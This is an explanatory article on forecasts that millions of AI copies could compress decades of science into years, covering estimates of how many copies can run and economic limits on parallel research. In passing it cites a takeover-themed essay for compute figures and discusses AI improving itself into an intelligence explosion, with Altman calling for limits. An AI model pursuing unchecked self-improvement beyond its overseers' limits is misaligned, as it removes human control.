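# How fast could many copies of advanced AI speed up science and the economy at once?

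## What do these forecasts say?

Some leaders of AI companies expect many copies of one advanced AI model, working at the same time, to make decades of scientific progress in a few years. The most important forecasters here are Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. Their companies build such models and sell access to them, so both men know the technology closely and also profit from high expectations of it. Their forecasts differ a good deal in size.

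### One model, many copies

These models are mostly large language models, programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. Each consists mainly of a very long list of numbers called weights. To train a model, the developer gives it vast amounts of text and many practice tasks, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to improve the output. Training takes months on many thousands of specialised chips and produces a file containing the final weights.

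Inference means running a finished model. A group of chips loads the model's weights, takes in text and produces an answer one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, roughly three quarters of an English word. Each running session is called a copy, or instance. A second copy needs more inference compute, the computing power for running a model, but no more training. Every new cancer specialist needs a decade or more of education, whereas a new copy of a model with oncology expertise can start within moments. Copies of one model share the same weights, so they have the same skills and gaps. They differ only in the text and tasks they are given.

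A copy of an AI is called a chatbot when it answers a single question, and an agent when it works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a browser. To fix a faulty program, for example, an agent opens the files, changes a line, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again, possibly for hours. An agent team is a group of agents that divide a project and combine their results.

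Making AI copies faster helps a project in a different way from adding more of them. A copy that thinks ten times faster than a person finishes a hundred-hour problem in ten hours. A thousand copies that think at human speed finish a thousand such problems in a hundred hours, but they solve each one no sooner than a person would, unless they can split it into parts.

Suppose a biology project needs twenty rounds of experiment, each taking one week of thought and three weeks of cell growth. The rounds are serial steps, meaning that each must wait for an earlier one to finish, however many workers there are. A human team needs eighty weeks. Copies that think a hundred times faster would cut the thinking from twenty weeks to about a day and a half, but the project would still take about sixty weeks because the cells grow no faster. With enough laboratories, a thousand copies could run a thousand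 such projects in the same sixty weeks.

### The "country of geniuses"

*Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's October 2024 essay on what could go right with AI, defines "powerful AI" as a model, probably similar in form to today's, that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, programming and writing. Such a model can do whatever a person can do through a computer, such as browsing the internet, ordering materials or directing an experiment. It completes tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification when a good employee would. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment remotely.

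Under the rest of Amodei's definition, the computers used to train the model can later run millions of copies of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can work on separate tasks or together on one, as human colleagues would, perhaps with some groups trained further to specialize. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

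Amodei rejects the idea that many copies of advanced AI would transform the world within seconds or days, because building hardware and running biological experiments take time. He finds it equally implausible that the extra intelligence would add very little, since he can think of hundreds of scientific and social problems on which a large group of very capable people would drastically speed up progress.

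To reason about the ground in between, he borrows from economics. Economists speak of the marginal return to labour or capital: how much one more unit adds while everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from another pilot. Amodei wants people to think about marginal returns to intelligence in the same way, and to ask of any task "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?" Once intelligence is abundant, something else becomes the scarce input. He offers a guess at five such factors:

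- The speed of the outside world. Cells, animals, machines and people respond at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another in sequence.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them. A far more intelligent physicist might not do drastically better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
- Intrinsic complexity. Some systems are chaotic, and even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people and computers can now.
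- Constraints from humans. These include laws, the rules for clinical trials, habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei's examples of technologies that worked but lost much of their impact to regulation or misplaced fear are nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and every computation needs some minimum of energy.

He thinks these factors heavily limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but that most gradually loosen as intelligence provides ways around them. For example, it might produce laboratory methods that replace animal experiments, or a better system of clinical trials. Physical laws are the exception, and cannot be worked around.

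### The "compressed 21st century"

Amodei trained as a scientist and worked in biology and neuroscience, and he draws his central number from those fields. He imagines a virtual biologist that does much more than analyse data. It would design experiments, have robots or people run them, and invent new methods. He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a tool for measuring living things or intervening in them, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks that many more talented researchers could increase the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more.

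His evidence for this is historical and fairly loose. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than random search. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize it could be used for general gene editing. He adds that many discoveries, "perhaps most", do not depend on one another, so copies could pursue them in parallel. His argument depends heavily on that last claim, which he supports mainly with his own experience in the field.

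He calls the result the "compressed 21st century", in which biology and medicine make the next 50 to 100 years of progress within 5 to 10 years. He applies the same framework to neuroscience and mental health. He expects outcomes such as the elimination of most cancer and a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years, though he concedes that he has no rigorous methodology for the list. The essay also covers economic development, governance and the meaning of work. The 5 to 10 years begin only once powerful AI exists, so someone who thinks such AI is decades away could still accept his forecast of how fast progress would then be.

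Clinical trials do not change his estimate much. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a small benefit. Trials of treatments with large effects go faster, and he cites the mRNA vaccines against COVID, which regulators approved in nine months. If each drug takes about a year from start to finish and many go through the process at once, radical change within a decade remains possible.

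Amodei forecasts a tenfold speedup rather than a hundredfold one because some steps must happen one after another. He is "very skeptical" of a century of biology in a single year, which would require too many things to go right the first time, including animal experiments and expensive new facilities. Yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, an average speedup of at least a hundredfold. The two positions are consistent if part of the delay is fixed. Experiments need a minimum number of rounds, each with its own waiting time, and one year has room for few rounds no matter how many projects run in parallel.

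### How the claim has grown

In an earlier interview reported by Windows Central, Altman imagined a smaller speedup, with the world's rate of scientific progress tripling, or perhaps rising tenfold, so that discoveries once expected to take ten years would be made in one.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on the risks of the same technology, Amodei repeats the 2024 definition and adds a thought experiment about the country's population. He asks the reader to imagine "say, 50 million people", all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and to respond as a national security adviser. He offers no calculation for the number there. His speeds do not quite agree either. The definition gives 10 to 100 times human speed, while in the thought experiment AI systems can operate "hundreds of times faster than humans" but the country takes only ten cognitive actions for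 each human one. He is explicit about the breadth of the claim, saying that the geniuses could divide their efforts among software design, cyber operations, research on physical technologies, relationship building and statecraft.

His view of AI's effect on AI research also seems to have changed. In a 2024 footnote, he assumed that powerful AI would probably help create still more powerful AI, but that the effect would be smaller than people might imagine because the returns to intelligence diminish. In 2026 he says that AI already writes much of Anthropic's code and is "substantially accelerating" work on the next generation of models.

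The larger figure came from a December 2026 podcast by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Says AI Could Compress Scientific Progress* (2026), Altman said that AI could help science advance as far in one year as it otherwise would in 100 to 1,000. The conversation itself appears to have been less definite. In a Chinese translation, 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), the interviewer is the first to mention squeezing a thousand years of invention into one. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, gives Altman's reply in English. Altman said that once models are much smarter than people, intuition is a poor guide to their abilities and pace, which might mean "a thousand years or a hundred years or something else". This sounds more like a description of how little he can predict than a forecast of at least 100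 years' progress in one.

| Forecast | Years of progress | Time taken | Average speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, earlier interview in Windows Central | 3 to 10 | 1 year | 3 to 10 times |
| Amodei, main estimate for biology | 50 to 100 | 5 to 10 years | about 10 times |
| Amodei, a possibility he is open to | 1,000 | 5 to 10 years | 100 to 200 times |
| Altman, December 2026, in EconoTimes | 100 to 1,000 | 1 year | 100 to 1,000 times |

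Even the low end of Altman's range is a century of progress in one year, a pace Amodei doubts. They may differ partly because Amodei has biology in mind, where researchers have to wait for cells to grow, while Altman means science in general, which includes fields without that delay, such as mathematics.

EconoTimes reports that Altman named computing power as the bottleneck, which new data centres could ease, and that he thought institutions might not absorb advances as quickly as machines produce them. A drug candidate that AI found within weeks would still need trials, manufacturing and regulatory approval. Asked about biology and medicine, Altman said he expected big progress but, in 凤凰网's translation, had no strong sense of how much the work would slow once it depended on data from the physical world. He said he had heard experts give very different predictions.

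Although he is one of the most optimistic forecasters, he also wants people to deliberately limit AI's self-improvement. Sanders quotes him as saying that "we are going to need limits about how fast and how far" AI may go in improving itself, because he is not confident that unrestricted self-improvement would end well for people.

### What has to be true

Each of these forecasts combines several claims into one number. A reader can accept some of the claims and doubt others, so it helps to consider them separately.

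The first requirement is that the copies match or beat the best human experts across most fields and keep working well for days or weeks without supervision. Adding copies cannot make up for a lack of ability, because if the model designs poor experiments, every copy will too. A model that excelled at mathematics and little else would speed up mathematics but not most of medicine.

There must also be enough copies. Amodei's figure of millions assumes that the computers that trained the model are then used to run it, but chips that are running copies can't train a successor at the same time. The assumption depends on whether the owners of the hardware have the chips, electricity and money to run that many copies, and whether the work is worth what it costs.

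The copies also need a way to divide the work. Amodei's forecast relies mostly on separate groups pursuing different discoveries at once, while Altman puts more emphasis on large teams working on a single problem. In another translation of the podcast, 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), Altman describes ten thousand agents working together with no leader and no concern for credit, abandoning an approach as soon as they find a better one. He calls this an additional dimension of scaling. The two forecasts depend on different assumptions, since research could contain thousands of independent problems but few that ten thousand agents can usefully work on together.

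The forecasts also assume that experiments, factories and trials will go faster, or that AI will find results that require fewer of them. Amodei's tenfold figure already allows for waiting time in the laboratory, but a hundredfold speed-up in a single year would leave almost no time for it.

Finally, people have to use what the copies produce. Amodei is fairly hopeful about medicine, where patients generally do get a drug once it exists, and less hopeful about technologies that depend on public acceptance. Altman has become more cautious about uptake in general. In an August 2026 interview, presented in Chinese in 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), he admitted that after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 he had expected AI to reshuffle the software industry quickly, and that he had underestimated how slowly the economy and people change. He gave the example that he has Codex, OpenAI's coding agent,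 but still clicks through his email, copies and pastes, and keeps a to-do list the way he has for twenty years.

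## How many copies could run at once?

Amodei gets his figure of millions of copies by dividing the computing power available for running models by the computing power needed to do one worker's job. Other researchers have made the same calculation in more detail. Their answers range from about 100,000 workers to several hundred million, mostly because they disagree about how much computing power one worker's job takes.

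### Dividing tokens by working days

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, take OpenAI as their example. The company has enough inference compute to generate roughly 10¹³ (ten trillion) tokens a day. To find how many tokens match one person's working day, they turn to RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which models worked for up to eight hours and wrote about 500,000 tokens per run. The division is then:

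10¹³ tokens per day ÷ 5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day = 2 × 10⁷, or 20 million researchers

The estimate of tokens per researcher-day could be ten times too high or too low, so the number of copies could be anywhere from 2 million to 200 million. Even the low end far exceeds the thousands of researchers whom the leading AI companies employ.

The 500,000-token figure is the least certain number here. It measures how much a model writes in eight hours, regardless of quality, and leaves out what the model reads. An agent rereads its files and its earlier work at almost every step. The blogger caseymilkweed quotes RE-Bench figures of about 29 million tokens read and 499,000 written per run in *Compute as People*. Each run cost about $123, compared with about $1,855 for a human expert.

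That is cheap for one researcher, but 20 million such runs would cost about $2.5 billion a day. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the whole third quarter of 2026, according to *Data Insights*, a series from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI trends. The comparison suggests that the true figure is more likely to be below 20 million than above it. It doesn't refute the 20 million, because prices have fallen since the RE-Bench runs and better reuse of text already read would have cut the bill.

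Chan and colleagues took their method from an October 2025 estimate by Epoch AI, *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* Epoch worked out OpenAI's daily output in two ways, from its chips and from the number of messages ChatGPT sends, and settled on about 19 trillion tokens. It then converted tokens into workers, again in two ways:

- People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing by that gives 80 million workers, but it treats a token from GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, as worth the same as a token of human thought.
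- On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens. A full day's work would then take 800,000 to 8 million, which gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

Epoch gets its headline figure of 7 million by combining the two conversions and taking the median, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The "tens of millions" that people sometimes quote comes from the same calculation. The second conversion seems better because it starts from what the model needed to do a job.

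### Dividing by the brain

An older method compares computers directly with brains by counting arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's inference chips perform about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. If a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP every second, those chips match about 100,000 brains. That is 70 times fewer workers than Epoch's median, 200 times fewer than Chan and colleagues' central estimate and 800 times fewer than the 80 million.

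The gap comes from the amount of computation assumed for a day's thought. GPT-5 needs perhaps 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so 240,000 tokens take at most about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. On the assumption above, a brain uses 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in 24 hours, at least 600 times as many. A factor of three arises because the brain method counts the whole day, while people work for eight hours of it. The rest arises because language models can write a passable page with far less computation than a brain seems to use, at least on the tasks they can do at all.

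The token method is the better guide for those tasks because it is based on measurements. The brain figure is more useful as a warning about the other tasks. If they need closer to a brain's worth of computation, the estimate could fall from 20 million researchers to 100,000.

The brain method can also produce very large numbers. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky supposed that training the first human-level AI would take 10³⁰ FLOP and that running it would take 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The training computers could then run it for a total of 10¹⁶ seconds, which is equivalent to running about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky assumed a tenth as much compute per copy as Epoch did, and 10³⁰ FLOP is about 270 times what OpenAI's inference chips could do in a year in 2025. Those two assumptions account for the whole difference between 300 million copies and 100,000.

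A third approach uses prices. On tasks that models can already do, caseymilkweed estimates that half an hour on an H100, an Nvidia chip often used as a unit of AI computing power, replaces an hour of expert labour. At that rate, the world's roughly 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 could do the work of 8 million people, or about 0.8% of the world's roughly one billion knowledge workers.

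| Estimate | Chips counted | What one worker needs | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | OpenAI, for inference | 500,000 tokens a day | 20 million |
| Epoch AI, thinking speed | OpenAI, for inference | 240,000 tokens a day | 80 million |
| Epoch AI, finished tasks | OpenAI, for inference | 800,000 to 8 million tokens a day | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Epoch AI, brain | OpenAI, for inference | 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 100,000 |
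| caseymilkweed | The world, end of 2024 | Half an H100 | 8 million |
| *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* | Those that trained the first human-level AI | 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | 300 million |

### What if experts cost more to run?

Chan and colleagues state their main assumption, that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's. There is good reason to doubt this, because developers have improved recent models partly by having them write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which uses more compute. If a model reaches expert level by reasoning for ten times longer, the same chips support a tenth as many experts.

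*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) stayed flat or rose, even though the price of any given result fell. It also cites a study by Erol and colleagues in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, but only 3.2-fold a year on problems from the AIME 2024 contest.

Companies' token use also suggests that fewer copies could run at once. Apple reportedly lets some software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) converts this into about 5 million written tokens at the prices of Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model. Meta's 85,000 employees average around 1 million each. These people still do part of their jobs themselves. If a copy that replaced one of them needed 5 million tokens a day, Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20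 million copies would fall to 2 million, the bottom of their range. Usage is also rising quickly, with the value of the coding-agent tokens that OpenAI's researchers use recently doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI.

### More copies or faster ones

In these estimates, a worker means one researcher's daily output, so a single copy can count as several workers. Epoch takes 35 tokens per second as roughly the slowest speed that users find acceptable. A copy writing at that speed around the clock produces 3 million tokens a day, or six researcher-days by Chan and colleagues' measure. About 3.3 million copies could therefore do the work of 20 million researchers, if they never had to wait for a program to finish or an experiment to run.

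The owner of the chips can also choose to run fewer copies at higher speed. To write each token, the chips read the model's weights from memory, and a single reading can serve hundreds of copies. In Epoch's idealized example of a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running the model Kimi K2.6, increasing the number of copies from 100 to 870 multiplies the rack's total output by about six and slows each copy by only 30%. Beyond 870, the chips' calculation speed limits output, so extra copies slow the others down without adding to the total.

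Spreading each copy over more chips speeds up the reading, but the chips then spend longer exchanging partial results. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, describes the trade-off, in its simplest form, as

time per token = 2L(√N − 1) + M/N

where N is the number of chips, M is the time one chip would need to read all the weights, and L is the total delay from one message for each of the many exchanges a token requires. The first term grows with N and the second shrinks, so there is a fastest possible setup, at N = (M/L)^(2/3), even for an owner who doesn't care about cost. At that point each token costs about three times the minimum.

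In 2024, the fastest service running Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized Meta model, on Nvidia chips produced about 150 tokens per second, within a factor of two of the limit Erdil calculates. That is roughly 18 times human speed, given Epoch's estimate that people think at about 8 tokens per second. Such hardware looks able to reach the lower end of Amodei's range of 10 to 100 times human speed. The upper end would need more than 800 tokens per second, which specialized chips or smaller models might reach.

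Customers can already pay for Anthropic's *Fast mode*, which runs the same model at up to 2.5 times the usual speed. It cost up to six times the standard price when it launched for Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*, and twice the standard price by May 2026, according to claudefa.st's *Fast mode*, an unofficial guide. At twice the price per token, a fixed budget pays for half as much total work, done by a fifth as many copies at once, each running 2.5 times as fast. That could be a good bargain for a project whose steps must be done in order, but a poor one for a thousand separate projects.

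### What changes the count

The cost of a given result is falling about 13-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026). Epoch AI's earlier *AI inference price trends* found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. At the 13-fold rate, chips that could initially run 2 million AI workers could run 26 million after one year.

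But these figures are for work of a fixed standard. Developers tend to spend the savings on larger models and longer reasoning, so the newest abilities stay expensive. caseymilkweed's projection that the world's chips could do the work of 1% of knowledge workers in 2025, 10% in 2026 and all of them in 2027 is weak on this point, because it assumes that costs fall tenfold every year and that all of the savings go into running more AI workers rather than better ones. More likely, the first expert-level system will start with fairly few copies, and their number will grow very quickly as the system gets cheaper to run.

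The supply of chips grows more slowly than costs fall. In the year to November 2026, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold by Epoch AI's measure, which accounts for memory and the links between chips, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Customers also want those chips, and in May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold. It expected the price of using large models to rise. For their figure, Chan and colleagues assume that OpenAI uses all of its inference compute for research, which would mean switching off ChatGPT.

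The number of copies that could run at once also depends heavily on how much text each one has to keep in view. Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch estimates that these chips could generate 20 billion tokens per second with Kimi K2.6 if each request came with 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million if it came with 128,000, as in a long agent session. If a researcher's daily work takes 500,000 tokens, even the lower rate would match 86 million researchers, though Kimi K2.6 is some way behind the best models.

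Electricity limits how many AI workers can run at once, even though each one needs little. Epoch AI describes a data centre in New Carlisle, built for Anthropic by Amazon, that has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and uses 1.1 gigawatts of electricity. At the rate behind Epoch's figure of 7 million workers, the site could run about 10 million, using some 110 watts each. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt centre costs $38 billion to build but only $0.9 billion a year to operate, so the main difficulty is building it.

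The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* projects that data centres will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, Asianet Newsable reported in November 2026. It lists slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment as the main constraints. A doubling over several years is small compared with a 13-fold annual fall in cost, so any rapid growth in the number of AI workers would have to come mostly from better software and more efficient chips.

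### Copies that can do the job

Epoch's figure of 7 million covers only tasks that AI can already complete. For any other task, the number of useful workers is zero, however many chips are available. Chan and colleagues describe a future expert-level system, but their token counts come from models below that level.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch gave six models some of its own staff's work. None of them met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead its index of AI ability.

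## Does more research labour mean faster progress?

Growth economists expect that doubling the number of researchers would less than double the speed of progress, so twenty million AI researchers would not make progress twenty million times faster than one. An economist at Epoch AI argues that, beyond some point, extra researchers add nothing until the tools for dividing up the work improve. The strength of these effects matters at least as much to Amodei's and Altman's forecasts as whether 2 million or 200 million copies can run.

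### Copying a factory and copying a research team

A car company can make twice as many cars by building a second, identical factory, but a second, identical research team may just repeat the first team's discovery, which adds almost nothing. Economists call ideas nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use one at the same time. Every factory in the world can use the same battery design, so nobody needs to invent it again.

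Phil Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, argues that more researchers speed up progress only to the extent that they can split the research into different useful tasks, work on them at the same time and combine the results. He makes this argument in the article *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), which summarizes his paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*.

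Some overlap between research projects is worthwhile, because nobody knows in advance which approach will work. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), a study for the US Air Force, modelled how many competing projects to run. Parallel projects may be the most efficient choice in the early, cheap stages of development, especially when seeking a large advance. Suppose each approach has an independent 10% chance of success. Ten approaches then give a 65% chance that at least one works, and fifty give more than 99%. The first ten add far more than the next forty, so returns diminish even if no team repeats another's work.

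### The idea production function

Economists often summarize all this in one equation, the idea production function. It links the pace of technical progress to research labour and to what people already know:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- A is the level of technology, for example how many transistors fit on a chip.
- dA/dt is how much A rises per unit of time.
- E is research effort, roughly the number of researchers weighted by how productive each one is.
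- λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, measures how well research effort adds up. At 1, twice the effort gives twice the pace. The lower λ is, the more the researchers duplicate one another's work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, then once technology has improved fourfold, the same team improves it at only half the earlier percentage rate.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies a version of this equation to AI research and gives examples of easy gains the field has already used up. Researchers can remove duplicated text from a model's training data only once, and the same goes for correcting a poor balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from.

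If λ is 0.5, a thousand times more researchers raise the pace by 1,000^0.5, or about 32 times. Small changes in λ make a large difference when the number of researchers jumps this much:

| λ | Pace with 1,000 times the researchers | Pace with 1,000,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
| 0.8 | about 250 times | about 63,000 times |
| 0.5 | about 32 times | 1,000 times |
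| 0.4 | about 16 times | about 250 times |

At a λ of 0.5, fifty times as many copies raise the pace of progress only about sevenfold. Copies that think fifty times faster avoid this penalty, because a faster copy doesn't duplicate anyone's work. That gives the owner of the chips another reason to run fewer copies at higher speed.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known evidence that β is above zero comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compares research effort with results across industries, products and firms. Its main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found the same pattern wherever they looked. For the US economy as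 a whole, they estimate that research effort has to double about every 13 years to keep growth constant.

The chip figures allow a rough estimate of β. Research effort rose 18-fold, a little over four doublings, while chip density doubled more than twenty times. For growth to stay constant, E^λ must rise as fast as A^β, so β is about a fifth of λ.

But the historical record lets us estimate only the ratio of λ to β. A λ of 1 with a β of 0.2 fits the record as well as a λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.1, but a thousandfold increase in researchers would multiply the pace of progress by 1,000 in the first case and by about 32 in the second. The evidence that ideas get harder to find is therefore little help in estimating how well a sudden influx of researchers could work in parallel.

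Because ideas get harder to find, a 32-fold jump in pace also wouldn't produce a century of progress in three years. Much of the progress people expect over the next century depends on research effort continuing to grow. Suppose effort would otherwise have doubled every 13 years, and λ is 0.5. A research workforce that jumped to a thousand times today's size and stayed there would then make the next 50 years of progress in about three years, but would need about 16 for the full century. A century of progress is the upper end of Amodei's range, and he expects it to take only 5 to 10 years. The number of copies would probably keep growing, though, which would shorten the 16 years.

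Some economists read the historical record differently. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* describes a rival group of theories, in which technology can grow exponentially even with a constant population. In these theories, growth hasn't sped up as the number of researchers has risen because they are spread over more and more products. Ideas about any one product need not be getting harder to find. If so, putting a million AI copies on a single problem could speed up progress on it. Moore's law counts against this view, though, because it concerns one kind of product and research productivity there has still fallen steeply.

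Tadepalli also objects that, because E adds up everyone's effort, the equation implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Some number of first-year computer-science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same doubt applies to a large number of mediocre copies. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, similarly argues that parallel agents mostly help solve many problems sooner and do much less to make harder problems solvable.

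### How much labour research can absorb

Trammell objects to what the equation implies at the extremes. With a λ below 1, each extra researcher adds less than the last, but enough of them can still produce any pace of progress. Suppose a factory's owner wants its productivity to double in ten minutes instead of the usual ten years. Progress would have to be about 526,000 times faster. At a λ of 0.5, the equation implies that roughly 280 billion times as many researchers would achieve this.

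He asks readers to picture a team trying to make a factory produce robots faster or more cheaply. Adding any number of today's engineers would not double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. Someone has to find a possible improvement, put it in place and test it, and a real gain probably takes several rounds of this. An accurate simulator of the production line would help, because the engineers could test many changes at the same time. Without one, extra staff can't eliminate the time these rounds take.

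Better tools, including better robots, can raise this limit. With them, a future team might redesign and rebuild the whole factory much more quickly. Trammell claims only that, at any given moment, there is a limit to how much labour research can absorb.

He uses "parallelization technology" to mean anything that lets researchers divide, carry out, coordinate and combine their work, such as the simulator or Anthropic's software for running teams of agents. The parallelization limit is the most research labour that can be used productively at one time with the tools then available. In the equation, E becomes the research labour available or the parallelization limit, whichever is smaller. If the limit in some field is 100,000 researchers, 20 million copies achieve no more there than 100,000 would. Buying more chips to run extra copies would add nothing, but a tool that doubled the limit would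 double the useful workforce.

Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than the difficulty of dividing up work, because ways of dividing it improved fast enough. If so, the historical data come almost entirely from periods when that difficulty didn't matter. The 18-fold increase in chip research was spread over more than four decades. But a company that automated its research could multiply its research workforce by a thousand in a year, and nobody has seen a field grow that fast.

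### Serial depth and coordination

Even a company with a huge number of chips couldn't run every possible AI experiment at once and keep the best result, because there are too many possibilities. Trammell calculates that even if each weight could only be 0 or 1, a model with 10 trillion weights would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross it. So researchers have to choose what to try, and they choose well by learning from earlier results.

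In practice, he sees two separate limits. One is serial depth, the number of steps in a piece of work that must happen one after another. In training, each adjustment of the weights starts from the result of the previous one. More chips allow more training runs side by side, but within each run the thousandth adjustment still can't start until the 999th has finished. Faster chips or a training method that needs fewer adjustments would shorten each run.

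*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) describes the same obstacle in individual problems. It argues that some problems, including some in mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and decision-making, are "inherently serial". For example, a weather model has to calculate Wednesday's weather before Thursday's, because Thursday's develops from it. The paper is about computation rather than research teams, but a research project that needs such a calculation has to wait for it.

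The other limit is coordination. Trammell points out that a million AI researchers are useful only if they can make plans that don't overlap, learn from one another's results, spread themselves over the promising directions and fit their work together. If each of a million copies writes 500,000 tokens a day, together they write 500 billion, far more than any one copy could read. Some copies would have to summarize the others' work, and the summaries would leave out details that someone needed.

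Coordination problems and slow experiments need different remedies. Better communication between agents would help with coordination, but even a company that solved that problem completely would still have to wait for a training run that takes three months.

### Three possible outcomes

The parallelization limit matters most for predictions of an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI so fast that years of progress take months or less. In the usual argument, AI researchers find better algorithms, which let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. Whether the loop accelerates depends on whether the research workforce grows faster than ideas get harder to find. Trammell also asks how fast the parallelization limit rises.

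Some invented numbers show how much this can change. Suppose that each new generation of AI triples the number of researchers that the same chips can support, that each generation takes twice as much research as the one before, and that the first takes a year. To keep the arithmetic simple, λ is 1. Trammell's three cases then look like this:

- **The limit rises at least as fast as the number of researchers.** The usual result holds. Each generation takes two-thirds as long as the last, and any number of generations fits into three years.
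- **The limit rises faster than the technological frontier but more slowly than the number of researchers.** The explosion still happens, but later. If the limit grows 2.5-fold per generation, each one takes 80% as long as the last, and the whole series takes up to five years.
- **The limit rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth.** Here that means doubling with each generation, so every generation takes a year. Automating research may have made growth faster than before, but it doesn't keep accelerating.

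In reality, something else would end the series long before an infinite number of generations.

Estimates of how fast AI algorithms have improved can still rule out an explosion in this model, because progress too slow to cause one without a parallelization limit would also be too slow with one. If the estimates show fast enough progress, an explosion still depends on how quickly the limit rises, which has yet to be measured.

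Forecasts that give dates are especially vulnerable to error. In a simulation from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, the point at which growth in the model becomes infinite. Trammell writes that the models economists and AI forecasters have used so far leave out parallelization technology. If he is right, such dates could be too early even where the direction of the forecast is correct.

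He still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, and he does not conclude that the limit will delay it. He notes that AI could speed up research without adding to the headcount. Each copy could improve much faster than people can at choosing promising research directions. AI researchers are also unlikely to leave and start competing firms, and according to some growth models, their staying would help progress a great deal.

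### How to measure the limit

Trammell says researchers have barely studied this limit. He proposes an experiment in which larger and larger groups of AI agents work on the same well-defined research problem for a fixed period, and the experimenters measure each group's progress. At some size, extra agents will mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way. The experimenters would then give the agents better coordination tools and see how much that size changes.

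His suggested problem is to make NanoGPT, a small language model, cheaper to train. In a public contest, people try to train such a model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, this took 45 minutes in early 2024 and 3 minutes by January 2025. The record stayed near 3 minutes until July 2025, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds over the next three months. The gains came from dozens of small changes, such as a better method for adjusting the weights and less precise arithmetic in one part of the model.

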